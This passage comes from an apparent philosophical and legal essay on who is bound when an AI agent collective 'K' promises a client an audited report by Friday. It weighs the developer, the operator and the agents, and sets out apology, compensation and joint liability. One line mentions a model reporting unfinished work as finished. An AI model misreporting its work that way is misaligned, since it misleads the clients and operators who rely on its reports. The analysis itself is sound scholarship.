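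If lawmakers instead let AI collectives register as companies, K could sign contracts and hold a bank account. It would have legal debts, but someone who doubted that K could make a promise would have no reason to change their mind.

### The developer

A developer's training affects how readily a model makes promises and whether it detects that it can't keep them. This is the best reason to hold the developer responsible for the planner's words, as Green and Michel do when they attribute a system's speech to its engineers. But the developer didn't choose the client, the deadline or the planner's role, and it probably doesn't know the client exists. The developer is therefore not bound by the planner's promise, just as a telephone manufacturer isn't bound by what its customers promise over the phone.

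Holding the developer to the promise is even stranger when the models are replaced. If the planner's model came from one company on Monday and another on Thursday, the obligation would either stay with the first company, whose model no longer does any of the work, or move to the second, whose model had made no promise. K's three roles might also run on models from three companies at once.

The client therefore cannot claim the report from a developer that only supplied a model. The operator might have a claim against the developer if, say, the developer had assured it that the model never reports unfinished work as finished. UNCITRAL's rules expressly leave such claims unaffected. When one company both develops and runs the system, as in Liang's case, it answers to the client because it is the operator.

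### Nobody

Suppose that K is only three agents passing drafts around, and that the planner wrote to the client without authority or any way to get the work done. On the strictest theories there was no promise, so nobody has to deliver a report on Friday. It would be wrong to treat someone as bound just because the client expected someone to be.

Even when nobody is bound to deliver the report, someone usually owes the client something. Someone let the planner write to clients, and if that was careless, the client can ask for an explanation and compensation for any money it lost. An operator that took a fee should refund it or supply the report, whoever wrote the message. Even Löhr, who thinks that a company often does not owe what its chatbot promises, accepts that the company can be liable for a defective product.

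The agreement about checking is more likely to have bound nobody. It involved no fee and no outsider, and if the agents could not commit themselves, the operator has no reason to take on the obligation in their place. The client would still suffer if the checks stopped, but its complaint would be based on the promise of an audited report.

### After a missed deadline

If Friday passes without a report, the client will want some repair, which may include the report itself, an explanation, an apology, or money. The parties differ greatly in what they could supply:

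| Party | What it could provide |
|---|---|
| K | A late report, an explanation, an apology, better records; money only if the operator gives it a budget |
| Monday's agents | At most, evidence from a saved copy |
| Current members | Work on the late report and on K's explanation |
| Operator | Staff to finish the report, a refund, compensation, changes to K |
| Developer | A better model, or compensation to the operator for a faulty one |

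Collins uses repair to distinguish parties that had an excuse from parties that never had an obligation. A person with a good excuse for breaking a promise should still do something, such as apologise or make up the loss. This doesn't apply to things that cannot make decisions, so nobody expects a broken thermostat to make amends for a cold house. If K's members lost the record through no fault of their own, and it still seems right for K to apologise and deliver late, that is some evidence that K was bound. It isn't conclusive, because people may want an apology from K only out of habit, or may really be addressing the operator.

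An apology from K need not be empty, even though it would come from a planner that learned of the promise that morning. A new chief executive can apologise for what the company did under the last one, and Pettit counts owning up to failures, in the hope of forgiveness, as part of being a person in his functional sense. K should say truthfully what went wrong, and the apology should lead to some change, such as an automatic reminder of every open promise, because it would be merely polite if K then lost the next promise in the same way.

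Monetary compensation is harder to require of K, which has no money and never will unless the law or the operator changes its position. A bankrupt person still owes his creditors, but he might inherit something next year. Vranas ties obligation to ability, so on that view K could not have an obligation to pay. Those who reject the view can say that K owes compensation it will never be able to pay, but this is of no practical use to the client. It makes more sense to hold K responsible for the repairs it can make and the operator responsible for the rest.

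K may also cease to exist before it can repair anything. When a person dies in debt, the estate pays what it can. If the operator closes K on Saturday, the operator keeps the fee, the client's accounts and a half-finished draft, and it should also take on K's unfinished obligations. Otherwise an operator could make its promises through collectives that own nothing and close each one when a client complained, which would give it a stronger version of the defence that failed for Air Canada. K's debt, if it has one, should therefore add to the operator's, not replace it.

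Nothing prevents both from being bound. A tenant and a guarantor can both owe the landlord the same rent, and one payment discharges both. In the same way, the operator could have a commitment to the client alongside K's:

C(operator, client, true, see that the client gets the audited report by Friday).

A report from K would fulfill both commitments. If the operator's staff wrote the report instead, the client would have no use for a second one, so K would have nothing left to deliver, though it might still owe an explanation.

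K and the operator can also differ in how much they are to blame. If the operator shuts down all three agents on Friday morning to save money, K has an excellent excuse, but the operator doesn't. If the operator gave K everything it needed and each member left the work to the others, K is at fault, but the operator still has to put things right because the client paid it for a report.
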